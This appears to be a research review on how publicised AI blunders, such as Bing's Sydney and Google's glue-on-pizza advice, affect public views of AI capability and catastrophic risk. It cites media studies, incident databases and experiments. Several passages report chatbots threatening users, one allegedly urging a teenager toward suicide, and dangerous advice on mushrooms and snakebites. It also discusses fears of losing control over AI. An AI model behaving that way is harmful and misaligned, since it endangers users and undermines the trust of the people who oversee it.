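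Critics who thought AI was oversold agreed with Microsoft that the chatbot had no mind but disagreed about how much that mattered. *The AI Mirror Test* (2023) quotes James Vincent of *The Verge* reminding readers that "chatbots are autocomplete tools". On 16 February, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mocked the launch in *The rise and fall of Microsoft's new Bing*. He compared Bing with Tay and with Galactica, a model that had lasted three days, and wondered whether it would outlast a lettuce.

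In an essay that Communications of the ACM republished, Marcus considered why Bing behaved so much worse than ChatGPT, a closely related chatbot. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Marcus suggested that Microsoft might have applied the same safeguard to a newer model and found that it no longer worked. If so, he argued, there was "zero guarantee" that any new version of a language model would be safe. He wanted Congress to find out what had happened.

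Marcus made this control inference even though he was sceptical of AI's abilities, which shows that people can have a low opinion of AI's intelligence without being complacent about it. In the C × U model, he had a low C and a high U. The harms he named were to mental health and marriages, though, not to the survival of humanity.

Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that "Sydney is a warning shot". He pointed out that nobody had programmed the threats and said developers "cannot bound what these systems do at all". He expected later systems of the same type to become a threat to humanity's existence. In its subheading, TIME called Bing's behaviour "a sign of worse to come", which is nearly the definition of signal value.

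Others with similar fears were much less impressed. *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* (2023), published by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in areas such as AI safety, was written by someone who thought AI might cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He nevertheless compared Bing to a video game shipped full of bugs. He feared AI that would make plans to achieve its goals and would therefore have a reason to seek power, and he doubted that Bing had goals in that sense. He also expected companies to take more care as their systems became more dangerous. He saw Bing mainly as evidence of a race in which companies might release products too early.

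In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, published on 28 February, Karnofsky asked whether Bing's behaviour was the first sign of the risks he had written about, and answered "yes and no". He thought the chatbot was probably acting out a kind of story from its training data and that the fault might be easy to fix, but he was disturbed that nobody could explain the behaviour. "You just don't know what you just made," he wrote of how companies build such systems. His inference about control is more careful than Leahy's, because it rests on the developers' ignorance and would hold even if Bing had been polite.

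The cause of the failure matters to all these arguments. On 15 February Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised what he called the "scary hypothesis" in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*: Bing might use a larger model, and such misbehaviour might be harder to remove from larger models. If so, the problem would get worse as AI improved. Commenters on the post favoured a more mundane explanation, that Microsoft had skipped the human-feedback training. They cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing to integrate the model without further training.

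A company that skips a safeguard shows carelessness rather than the lack of control that a failed safeguard would show. The *Journal*'s report therefore weakens the control inference and strengthens the case for distrust. Either conclusion could raise a person's U, but the remedies differ. Regulators can punish carelessness, but punishment will not help if nobody knows how to control the system.

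Safety advocates also disagreed about what the public would learn. *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world?* is a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, whose movement supports much of the work on catastrophic risk. One participant took the headlines as strong evidence that people might accept that AI could be harmful overall. Another imagined someone hearing about misaligned AI and replying, "They shut that down". Karnofsky also worried about possible "false reassurance" because he expected Microsoft to make the chatbot less strange. A company's quick repair could therefore lower concern even if the failure had raised it.

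### Glue on pizza

Google announced in May 2024 that it was bringing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. On 22 May a user posted its answer to the search "cheese not sticking to pizza", and the next day another user posted its advice on eating rocks, according to Digital Trends. The pizza answer recommended about an eighth of a cup of "non-toxic glue". That suggestion came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit, according to 404 Media, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google's A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza*. The advice on eating rocks came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper.

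The AI Overviews story spread more easily than Bing's had because anyone in America could type an odd question into Google and capture the answer in one screenshot. Search Engine Roundtable reproduced a post asking people to tag bad answers so that a dedicated account could "collect and amplify" them. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* made a pizza with glue in the sauce, as an AI Overview had suggested.

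People also invented blunders. In its 30 May account, *AI Overviews*, Google described a "very large number" of faked screenshots, including some that implied the feature had given dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy, depression and leaving dogs in cars. Google said those answers had never appeared. SARF starts with a risk event, but some of the signals here did not come from one. A reader who saw only the images could hardly tell real answers from fake ones, and even the genuine glue answer looked like a hoax.

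BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* reported that Google first called the errors "isolated examples". In its later account, Google blamed gaps in the web more than the model. It said that almost nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat and that a supplier of geological software had republished the *Onion* article, so the system found one of the few pages on the subject and summarised it faithfully. Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including limits on satire and on posts by ordinary users. It added that fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an AI Overview had violated its content policies. That figure covers harmful or obscene answers rather than all errors, since an answer can be wrong without breaking the policy.

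The repair was also incomplete. On 12 June, Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, described the recommendation to put glue on pizza as persistent. According to OODA Loop, five AI experts had already told the newsletter Tech Brief that some of the faults might not be fixable soon. OODA Loop also noted that Google was removing some bad results by hand.

In their defence, Google and Microsoft both said the failures were rare, blamed unusual behaviour by users, and argued that testing before release could not replace use by the public. Google had red-teamed AI Overviews, meaning that testers deliberately tried to make it fail, but wrote that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using" it. Google's account, like Microsoft's, fits the null hypothesis.

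Critics of AI hype saw a failure of understanding. Marcus told *The Verge* on 24 May, in remarks that beSpacific reproduced, that many AI companies were "selling dreams" that their systems would go from 80% correct to 100%. He thought the first 80% was fairly easy, because it meant approximating a large amount of human data, but the rest was extremely hard. AOL's *How Google's malfunctioning AI risks ruining the internet* criticised the system for drawing on sources "that no human would endorse". Also on 24 May, Willison (2024), in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, called gullibility "a fundamental trait of all LLMs" (large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots).

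These are inferences about AI's capabilities, but they concern search engines and business promises, not catastrophe. Gullibility would be a poor safeguard against catastrophe anyway, because criminals could more easily misuse an AI that treats whatever it reads as true.

A counterpart to Leahy is hard to find in the coverage of AI Overviews. Search Engine Roundtable collected headlines about dangerous or wacky answers and the decline of Google. Advice about glue contains no threat or apparent wish to escape, so it gives little support to fears of losing human control. The 80,000 Hours argument about Bing applies better. A company under competitive pressure had again released a product that was not ready, and the author had expected that pattern in all AI systems, "whether they're dangerous or not".

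Some of AI Overviews' less funny errors were more harmful. It misidentified poisonous mushrooms and gave bad advice on rattlesnake bites, according to Indicator. Proof News' *Lessons From Google's AI Mistakes* argued that subtle errors were the most likely to fool people. For example, a search for the cost of commuting in the San Francisco Bay Area highlighted the answer "$16 to $25 per hour", which was a gig worker's pay. Errors like that don't make good jokes, so AI Overviews became known for a blunder that almost no user would have acted on. Willison had heard that AI companies talk internally about "screenshot attacks", bugs whose main danger is an embarrassing screenshot. A company that prioritizes those bugs may leave subtler errors unfixed.

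### A car wash in 2026

A consumer blunder of early 2026 was more like Google's glue advice than the Bing episode. People asked chatbots whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and several leading models recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. Anyone could see the mistake and nobody was hurt, as when chatbots miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

The joke, like the glue answer, suggests that a system that gives such an answer does not understand the world. By 2026 this was a weaker argument, because the models that failed the riddle could do much harder work than the ones Google had used two years earlier. A sceptic can still say that the error reveals a lack of common sense, and a company can still say that the question is a trick and that the next version will pass. But few people would see defiance in advice to walk to a car wash.

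Control inference also survived into 2026. In one clear example, a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The story of AI might be this* wrote about the death of a 14-year-old whom a chatbot had allegedly told to kill himself, and asked "what hope do we have of controlling a more-advanced AI". The reasoning is the same as Leahy's about Sydney, but the event was a serious incident rather than a blunder, so the example doesn't show whether a harmless failure would still lead anyone to the same conclusion.

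### Commentators, the public and the blunders nobody noticed

All these quotations come from people with a professional interest in AI, and most of them interpreted the blunders predictably. Microsoft had a product to sell, Marcus was a known critic of language models, and Leahy ran an AI safety company. They might have said much the same even if the blunders had not changed their minds. We can learn from their remarks which interpretations were available to the public, but not how many people adopted them.

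Roose did change his mind. A week before his column, he had written that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. Afterwards, he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such systems, and he worried that they might eventually become able to carry out dangerous acts on their own. He knew the chatbot was only predicting words, but he still had trouble sleeping. Readers who only glanced at the headline, without having spent two hours talking to the chatbot as he had, might have felt none of this. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, interpreted the same transcript as improvisation in which the chatbot played along with Roose.

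Bing's chatbot and AI Overviews are famous because stations amplified them, so they cannot show how often a blunder goes unnoticed. In a related comment on Hubinger's post, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people apply the label only to events that have already convinced them. He noted that several nuclear accidents more serious than Three Mile Island are now obscure.

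Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called Sydney for more than a year. A spokesperson told Futurism that these tests used earlier models. Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing, wrote that they had run mostly in India and Indonesia and had drawn "literally zero negative feedback of this type". But Marcus, in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, found complaints about Sydney's behaviour on Microsoft's support forum from November and December 2022. Those users had encountered something close to the chatbot that later alarmed Roose, and for more than two months hardly anyone outside Microsoft heard what they had reported.

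## What news and social media amplify

Several teams have counted the AI risks that appear in large collections of tweets and news articles. None set out to compare coverage of blunders with coverage of catastrophic risk, so any comparison has to rely on categories they designed for other purposes. In the count that comes closest to a direct comparison, ordinary errors appear about twice as often as existential risks, and both are a small part of the coverage.

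### Extinction on Twitter before ChatGPT

Neri and Cozman applied SARF to tweets about AI from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to associate AI with risk. People mostly had existential risk in mind, meaning that AI might cause human extinction, and this image of AI became popular after the last quarter of 2014. In December of that year, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end mankind. Neri and Cozman concluded that experts' public statements, rather than actual disasters, had shaped the perception of AI risk up to then.

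A physicist's warning fits SARF awkwardly because it is not a risk event, yet this one had some of the secondary effects that the framework describes. Neri and Cozman mention new companies and institutes, and a White House policy initiative. The association between AI and extinction was already more than a year old when Microsoft's Tay failed in March 2016, so catastrophic risk can become a popular subject without a blunder.

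The study explains how extinction entered public discussion long before the expert warnings of 2023 and 2026. But it ended four years before ChatGPT's release, when few people used chatbots, so it can't show whether blunders have since drawn attention away from extinction.

Serious warnings about AI can attract an audience on YouTube, as can its funny side. *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) cites a study by Schwarz of 501 of the most-viewed videos about AI. The more a video emphasized AI as a threat to society, the more likely users were to watch and comment on it. Those threats were not necessarily catastrophic.

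### South Korean news and its readers

Kim and Jung's study covers January 2023 to June 2024. They collected 56,468 articles that mentioned generative AI from 115 South Korean outlets on Naver, the country's largest web portal, along with 68,393 of the most-liked reader comments. They then used software to sort each article sentence and the longer comments into topics by meaning.

Business dominated the news coverage, where the six largest topics were the use of generative AI in companies, robots, new products, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, company profits, and investing in shares. The largest topic in the comments was short selling, or betting that a share price will fall.

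To find out which risks people were discussing, Kim and Jung took 22 risks of generative AI from an earlier review of government guidelines. They turned each risk's definition, and the text in each topic, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Kim and Jung treated scores below 0.5 as not meaningful. Cybersecurity scored highest in the news (0.576), followed by misuse, industry disruption, governance and hallucination (0.508). In the comments, only misuse (0.507) and industry disruption (0.506) scored above 0.5.

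Hallucination, the production of nonsensical or incorrect output, is the item closest to a consumer blunder. It barely passed in the news and was not among the top five in the comments. Catastrophic risk was not on the list. The nearest item was governance, whose definition mentions human control over AI but also data fragmentation. The method therefore could not have detected worry about extinction, however common it was. One reader's comment, which appears under "cryptocurrencies and damages", said that ChatGPT brought to mind the film *Terminator* and a world where machines keep people as servants.

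Cosine similarity also measures similarity in wording rather than concern about risk, so a positive article about a cybersecurity start-up would raise the cybersecurity score. The more useful result is that readers often raised other subjects even when commenting directly below the articles, and Kim and Jung concluded that the news had only a limited amplifying effect. Heavy coverage of a blunder therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will discuss it, let alone draw a particular lesson from it.

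### Which harms English-language news covers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) comes closest to counting news coverage of both blunders and catastrophic risk. The researchers collected English-language online news from January 2022 to October 2024, a period that includes Bing's threats and Google's glue advice. They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out articles that described harms from AI and summarise each harm in a sentence. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles in 27 countries. Two of the researchers then sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand.

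Of those 1,060 harms, 38 (3.6%) were existential, a category that covers extinction, loss of control and AI that works against human interests. Two other categories resemble blunders. There were 54 "information risks", which include hallucinations and low-quality AI content, and 20 "performance risks", which are malfunctions and limitations. Together they made up 7.0% of the sample, almost twice the existential share. Economic harms made up 13.2%.

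The two-to-one ratio is rough. A warning that AI might fill the web with junk counts as an information risk even if no product has failed, and a passing mention of hallucination in a banking article counts as much as a front-page story about Sydney. The ratio measures how often journalists mention a type of harm, not how many people read about it or how long they remember it.

GPT-4o sorted the remaining harms, and existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the articles. That is higher than the 3.6% in the hand-sorted sample partly because the average article described about three harms. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%.

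There is no matching figure for blunders because the researchers reported only the categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases that the human coders had found. It found 56% of the information risks and 49% of the wider group that included performance risks. It found 95% of the existential risks, but the coders disagreed with a quarter of its existential labels. If its error rates were the same across all the articles, the true share would be about 5.7% rather than 7.24%. The prompt printed in the appendix also defines existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, apparently because someone pasted in the wrong definition, but the model seems to have relied on the label instead.

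Coverage of existential risk varied moderately by region and political leaning. It appeared in 9.0% of articles in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7% in North America, and was least common in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it in 9.1% of articles and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. Allaham and colleagues concluded that the news media focused more on tangible, present harms than on the dangers of superintelligence that public figures emphasise.

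A companion paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), examined 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period, this time using the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published lists of AI risks. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned each of four categories; an article could mention several.

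| Country | Articles | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Safety, failures and limitations | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.1% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8% | 38.0% | 18.9% | 18.4% |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 14.8% | 16.4% |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 14.4% | 21.9% |
| Israel | 266 | 25.2% | 35.0% | 21.4% | 15.4% |
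| South Africa | 206 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 18.4% | 18.9% |

The column that seems most relevant, "Safety, failures and limitations", combines two categories that need separating, AI that is too unreliable to do its job and AI that is capable enough to cause mass harm. The other columns don't help separate them, since a wrong answer from a chatbot could also count as misinformation, and a weapon designed with AI would count as malicious use.

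The researchers noticed a political difference within the safety category in the United States. Left-leaning outlets wrote about AI's lack of ability and its weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and the loss of control over civilisation. If this pattern is general, readers on the left see more coverage from which to infer how capable AI is, and readers on the right see more about catastrophe itself. But the evidence for the pattern is a handful of quoted examples rather than a count of articles.

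The same paper describes a blunder that doesn't fit neatly into any of the four mechanisms. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of America's founding fathers as people of colour. Right-leaning outlets reported the mistake as political bias, so it fell under discrimination, a category that appeared in 36.1% of their articles and 24.9% of those from left-leaning outlets. A reader who agreed that it was political bias might conclude that Google had control of its AI and was using it for the wrong ends. That could make her more worried about powerful companies misusing AI, but no more worried about AI escaping control.

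The same team drew both papers' samples from the same news archive, so the papers are not independent evidence. The team could retrieve only 26% of the articles it had identified for the first paper and 17.5% for the second, mainly because of paywalls and missing pages.

### AI among other hazards

Before ChatGPT, AI was a minor subject in American risk news. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) analysed 271,854 articles that 17 US outlets published between January 2000 and July 2021. Every article used the word "risk" and at least one related term, such as "harm" or "safety". Technology accounted for 6% of them, the same share as the environment. Entertainment, which includes sports injuries, accounted for 14%.

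Bryce and colleagues also looked for "signal events", which they defined as events that caused unusually heavy coverage on at least two days within a month, with at least 15 articles on each day, or about one per outlet. Only 14 events in two decades qualified, among them the Iraq war, Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. The only one in technology was the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 did not qualify, and Tay is not on the list either.

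By that standard, a blunder would need an enormous amount of news coverage to rank with other hazards. Nobody has applied the test to the years since ChatGPT's release, so it is unknown whether coverage of Bing's chatbot would have met it. The search terms would also miss coverage of many blunders, since a columnist can mock a chatbot that recommends eating rocks without using the word "risk".

The study contains direct evidence that one subject can displace others in the news. During the COVID-19 pandemic, coverage of opioids and of women's health fell, which the researchers call a "crowding out" effect. But the total amount of risk news rose by 72%. An AI blunder could likewise take a technology reporter's time away from an article on catastrophic risk, or lead an editor to run more articles of every kind about AI.

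### How a message changes in the retelling

Much of what people know about a risk comes from other people. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested what happens to such information as it is passed on, using 154 participants in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read a balanced set of articles and wrote a message for the next person, who wrote one in turn, and so on through eight positions. Seven chains discussed nuclear energy and seven discussed food additives, which the participants dreaded less.

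Messages about nuclear energy grew more negative as they moved along the chain, while those about food additives showed no significant trend. Across all positions in the chain, 74% of statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives.

Jagiello and Hills found no significant difference between nuclear energy and food additives in how the share of negative statements changed with retelling. Participants also rated both topics as more dangerous after reading and writing about them, by similar amounts, even though food additives are less dreaded. The study is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that catastrophic AI risk, like nuclear energy, would grow grimmer with each retelling while a silly chatbot error would follow a different trend.

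The experiment also bears on corrections. Each chain split in two after the fifth person, with one sixth person reading the original articles as well as the latest message and the other reading only the message. Those who read the articles distorted 20% of the statements they passed on, compared with 61% for those who did not, but their messages were no less negative. Google's explanation of AI Overviews may similarly have helped people reject the faked screenshots without improving their opinion of the product.

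People can pass on a screenshot unchanged, unlike a message they retell. The experiment therefore applies better to cases where people describe a blunder from memory, or where a writer relies on other people's accounts, as Karnofsky did with Bing. It also measured worry about only one topic, so it can't show whether gloomy talk about chatbots makes people more afraid of human extinction.

### Why incident databases cannot measure how often AI fails

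The best-known public database of AI failures, the AI Incident Database, relies on the press, as does another run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both therefore record which failures became news. Members of the public submit reports to the AI Incident Database, which held about 1,200 incidents by October 2025.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities. In simple form:

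recorded incidents = uses of AI × failures per use × share of failures reported

Suppose people ask a chatbot a billion questions in a year, it fails once in a million answers, and the press reports 1% of the failures. A database of press-reported incidents gains 10 entries. The next year, people ask twice as many questions, the failure rate halves, and the press reports 3% of the failures. The database gains 30 entries, although the chatbot has become twice as reliable. These numbers are invented, because nobody outside the AI companies knows the real ones.

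Database entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, which they estimated represented two cases, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases. The 2025 estimate was so much higher because some of those entries summarised a general warning or a company's own figures.

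Journalists also tend to report surprising or controversial incidents, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, says the records favour acute and alarming events over slow harms such as emotional dependence. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident records over-represent large, English-speaking companies. In its data, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. That may reflect how many people use and watch the two companies' products rather than how often the products fail.

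An absurd answer from ChatGPT or Google meets all these conditions, so famous blunders are probably over-represented. Unnoticed blunders, like the complaints about Sydney that sat on Microsoft's support forum for months, are almost all missing. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the same bias in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, with too many high-profile cases and too few minor ones.

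Driverless cars are an exception because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and publishes the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. No comparable rule requires companies to report their chatbots' silly answers. The incident-reporting laws in the European Union and California cover serious or catastrophic events.

The databases can also act as amplification stations. Abraham and colleagues recount that the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post describing deepfake fraud as "a default business model", a stronger claim than the news reports it had collected. Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed it to a study.

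### The comparison nobody has made

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to count coverage of trivial and severe AI incidents separately. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) assembled 9,705 news articles from three incident databases and notes that an MIT project grades the incidents in one of them by severity of harm. But a researcher could not measure coverage by adding up the articles listed under each incident, because the same event can appear in more than one database, and *From Incidents to Insights* warns that the number of reports attached to an incident is not a true measure of the attention it received. The researcher would have to choose a fixed set of outlets and count their stories about each incident. To test whether blunders displace coverage of catastrophic risk, the researcher would also need to check whether articles about catastrophic risk became rarer in the weeks after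 a blunder, and how many stories about the blunder mentioned catastrophic risk.

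## Experiments on what people conclude from one AI error

Counts of news articles show only which failures people could have read about. Experiments are better suited to studying what people conclude from those failures, because researchers randomly assign who sees which error. If the groups then give different answers, the likely cause is the error rather than differences in how closely people follow technology news.

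The experiments show fairly clearly that people can draw broad conclusions from mistakes a human would not make, and that they judge other AIs more harshly after one fails. But the researchers mostly asked how accurate people expected an AI to be, whether they trusted it and whether they would use it, and none asked about catastrophe. The results are therefore relevant to the early steps of capability inference and distrust spillover, and only loosely to control inference.

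### Human projection

An error seems especially damning if a child could have avoided it. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, trace this to human projection, the habit of judging an AI by what is easy or hard for people. In their theory, people follow the usual practice of treating failure on an easy task as stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one, but they also make the doubtful assumption that tasks easy for people are easy for AI.

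The ordinary part, called the ability model, resembles how a teacher assesses a pupil. The teacher assumes the pupil has a single level of ability, θ, and each task a level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. As tasks get harder, an able pupil's success rate falls proportionally less than a weak pupil's.

Failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that able pupils fail an easy sum 2% of the time and weak pupils fail it 20% of the time, while on a hard sum the figures are 50% and 80%. A teacher who thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be able or weak should put the chance that he is weak at 91% if he fails the easy sum (0.20 / 0.22), but at only 62% if he fails the hard one (0.80 / 1.30). Solving the hard sum, however, should convince her that he is able much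 more than solving the easy one.

The doubtful assumption is that AI finds the same things hard as people do. Dreyfuss and Raux write it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. Someone with a λ of 1 applies the teacher's reasoning to ChatGPT unchanged. If the chatbot miscounts the letters in "strawberry", she thinks it has failed the easiest of tasks and is probably even worse at harder ones.

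To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people had little to do with their difficulty for an AI. They took 414 multiple-choice maths questions from an international school test and had adults answer them to measure how hard each one was. In August 2023 they put the same questions to ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and it failed about a fifth of the questions whether people found them easy or hard. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so its scores don't show what AI can do now, but the experiment needed only a system whose mistakes did not follow the human pattern.

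The researchers then paid 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, and 222 people to predict the same for a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other. On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of being right and the human a 64% chance. But they expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that people find harder. They put its chances at about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, although its real success rate hardly varied. For the human, the predictions fell from about 85% to 30%.

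The slope for ChatGPT may have been gentler because people thought that computers are good at maths, not because they projected only a little. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the human, they found almost the same slope as for the AI.

In the next stage, participants predicted ChatGPT's result on a hard question, learned how it had done on a different question, and predicted again. Those who saw it fail an easy question lowered their estimates more than those who saw it fail a hard one, as the theory predicts. But the difference was modest. The researchers' regression implies a gap of about five percentage points between a typical easy failure and a typical hard one, compared with about 13 points between a hard success and an easy one.

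People therefore responded to impressive successes as well as to silly mistakes. Raux made the same point in an interview with Zaino (2025), *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, contrasting the strawberry error with AI's ability to solve some of the world's hardest maths problems. Readers of AI news see both kinds of story, so a report of a difficult proof could easily reverse the effect of a miscounted letter on their estimate of AI's ability. This makes a lasting fall in C, the capability term in the C × U model, less likely.

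### Why people find uneven ability hard to accept

Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that someone who projects fully will never settle on using AI for some tasks and people for others. If she sees the AI beat humans at one task, she infers that it is more capable overall and must beat them at the rest. If she sees it lose, she stops using it altogether.

In one experiment, 117 people assigned 60 maths problems one at a time to either a human or an AI and saw each result. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems. When the researchers called the AI Morgan, gave it a human-like logo and made its sample answers appear as if someone were typing them, 34% of participants ended up assigning it every problem. When they presented it as a "black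 box", only 15% did. In an earlier, larger sample, participants also over-relied on the AI less when it was presented as a black box.

A chatbot that talks about its feelings, as Bing's did, should therefore invite more projection than an unsigned summary at the top of a search page. A reader who treats the chatbot as a person may conclude from an absurd mistake that it is generally stupid, or from fluent conversation that it is generally intelligent.

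An older paper, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), also found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This is the most useful result on capability inference in the early research because it explains how one trivial failure could affect someone's opinion of a very different skill. However, the experiments only covered skills the AI already had or lacked, not ones it might acquire later.

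### The parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux's field experiment comes closer to a consumer AI blunder. It used Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData, a website the economist Emily Oster created to give parents research-based advice. Dewey matched each question to the nearest one in a library that the website's staff had checked, rather than writing its own answer. When the match was poor, the parent received sound advice about a different question.

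Some of these mismatches were much stranger than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about whether to put the seat in the front or back of the car is useless, but a person might misunderstand the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much harder to excuse. The researchers had other parents rate how useful such answers were and how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. From real conversations, they assembled five pairs of answers that were equally useless but differed in how reasonable they seemed. By this measure, advice to put glue on pizza is extremely unreasonable.

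The participants were 905 parents and expectant parents in the United States. Each read three good answers from Dewey, then two failures. The failures were reasonable for 451 participants and unreasonable for the other 454. After every answer, participants estimated how often Dewey would be right and rated how much they trusted it.

Both groups lost confidence after the failures, but the unreasonable answers reduced it more. The drop in expected performance was 80% larger than in the other group, and the drop in trust was 75% larger. These percentages compare the sizes of the two groups' drops, so they do not mean that the parents' confidence fell by 80%.

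Participants' behaviour also differed when they were offered a choice at the end between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey a question. Those percentages represent only about fifteen and six people, so the effect on real use is much less certain than the effect on the choice of link.

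Because the answers were equally unhelpful, the experiment is strong evidence that absurdity itself does damage. It also shows that the damage can be undeserved, since parents rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful and a bizarre mismatch revealed little about how often it went wrong. Even so, Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call human projection a bias. Most people know very little about how a given AI works, so it may be sensible to start from what they know about other people.

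### When absurd errors made little difference

A later experiment did not find the expected effect on use. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complicated diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

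More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But the difficulty of the diagrams the tool had failed on hardly mattered. Participants bid 23 cents on average after seeing it fail on easy diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail on hard ones, a difference that could well be due to chance. The researchers had predicted a clear difference and registered that prediction in advance, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

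Easy errors did slightly more harm to participants' opinions of how useful AI was to them. The questions were about AI in general, such as "Using AI increases my productivity", so participants' disappointment seems to have extended a little beyond the diagram tool.

The parents saw two failures and had to guess how common such failures were, while the participants in the diagram experiment saw ten results and a summary of the error rate. Once people know that a tool fails three times in ten, the silliness of the failures may matter less. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people may accept an AI with an inhuman pattern of errors as long as the pattern is easy to see. People who see a viral screenshot are more like the parents, because the screenshot shows neither an error rate nor a pattern.

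Anthis and colleagues also found that easy errors hurt the tool's standing most among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After seeing five easy failures, these participants bid about nine cents less than those who regularly followed the subject. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, blunders most affect people who get the least other information about AI, and a widely shared joke may be one of the few AI stories that reach them.

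Other experiments give further reason to doubt that a single error transforms people's opinions. Biswas and colleagues found that people revise their estimates of an AI's accuracy slowly. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people received an AI's advice on a series of questions. When the AI contradicted an answer they were at least 90% sure of and they barely changed their minds, they moved their estimates on the next question in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. People who rarely listened to the AI in the first place supplied a disproportionate share of these cases, and the pattern became mixed when the researchers accounted for this, so the difference is weak evidence that people give up on an AI after an obvious mistake.

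### From one AI to all of them

Human projection concerns what people infer about the AI that failed, while Longoni and colleagues studied what people infer about other AI systems. Across 13 studies with 3,724 participants, people generalised AI failures more broadly than failures by human officials, an effect the researchers call algorithmic transference. The cases included the Arkansas algorithm that cut a disabled woman's home care, and others involving unemployment benefits, accusations of fraud and complaints to a consumer watchdog.

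People with technical knowledge also generalised more from an algorithm's error than from a person's. In a sample of people who worked or had trained in computing, participants rated the likelihood of another algorithm's error at 5.30 out of 7 and another person's at 4.78. In a sample that matched the US population, the ratings were 4.81 and 4.30, which is nearly the same gap. Scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI did not predict who would generalise more, but discomfort with new technology did.

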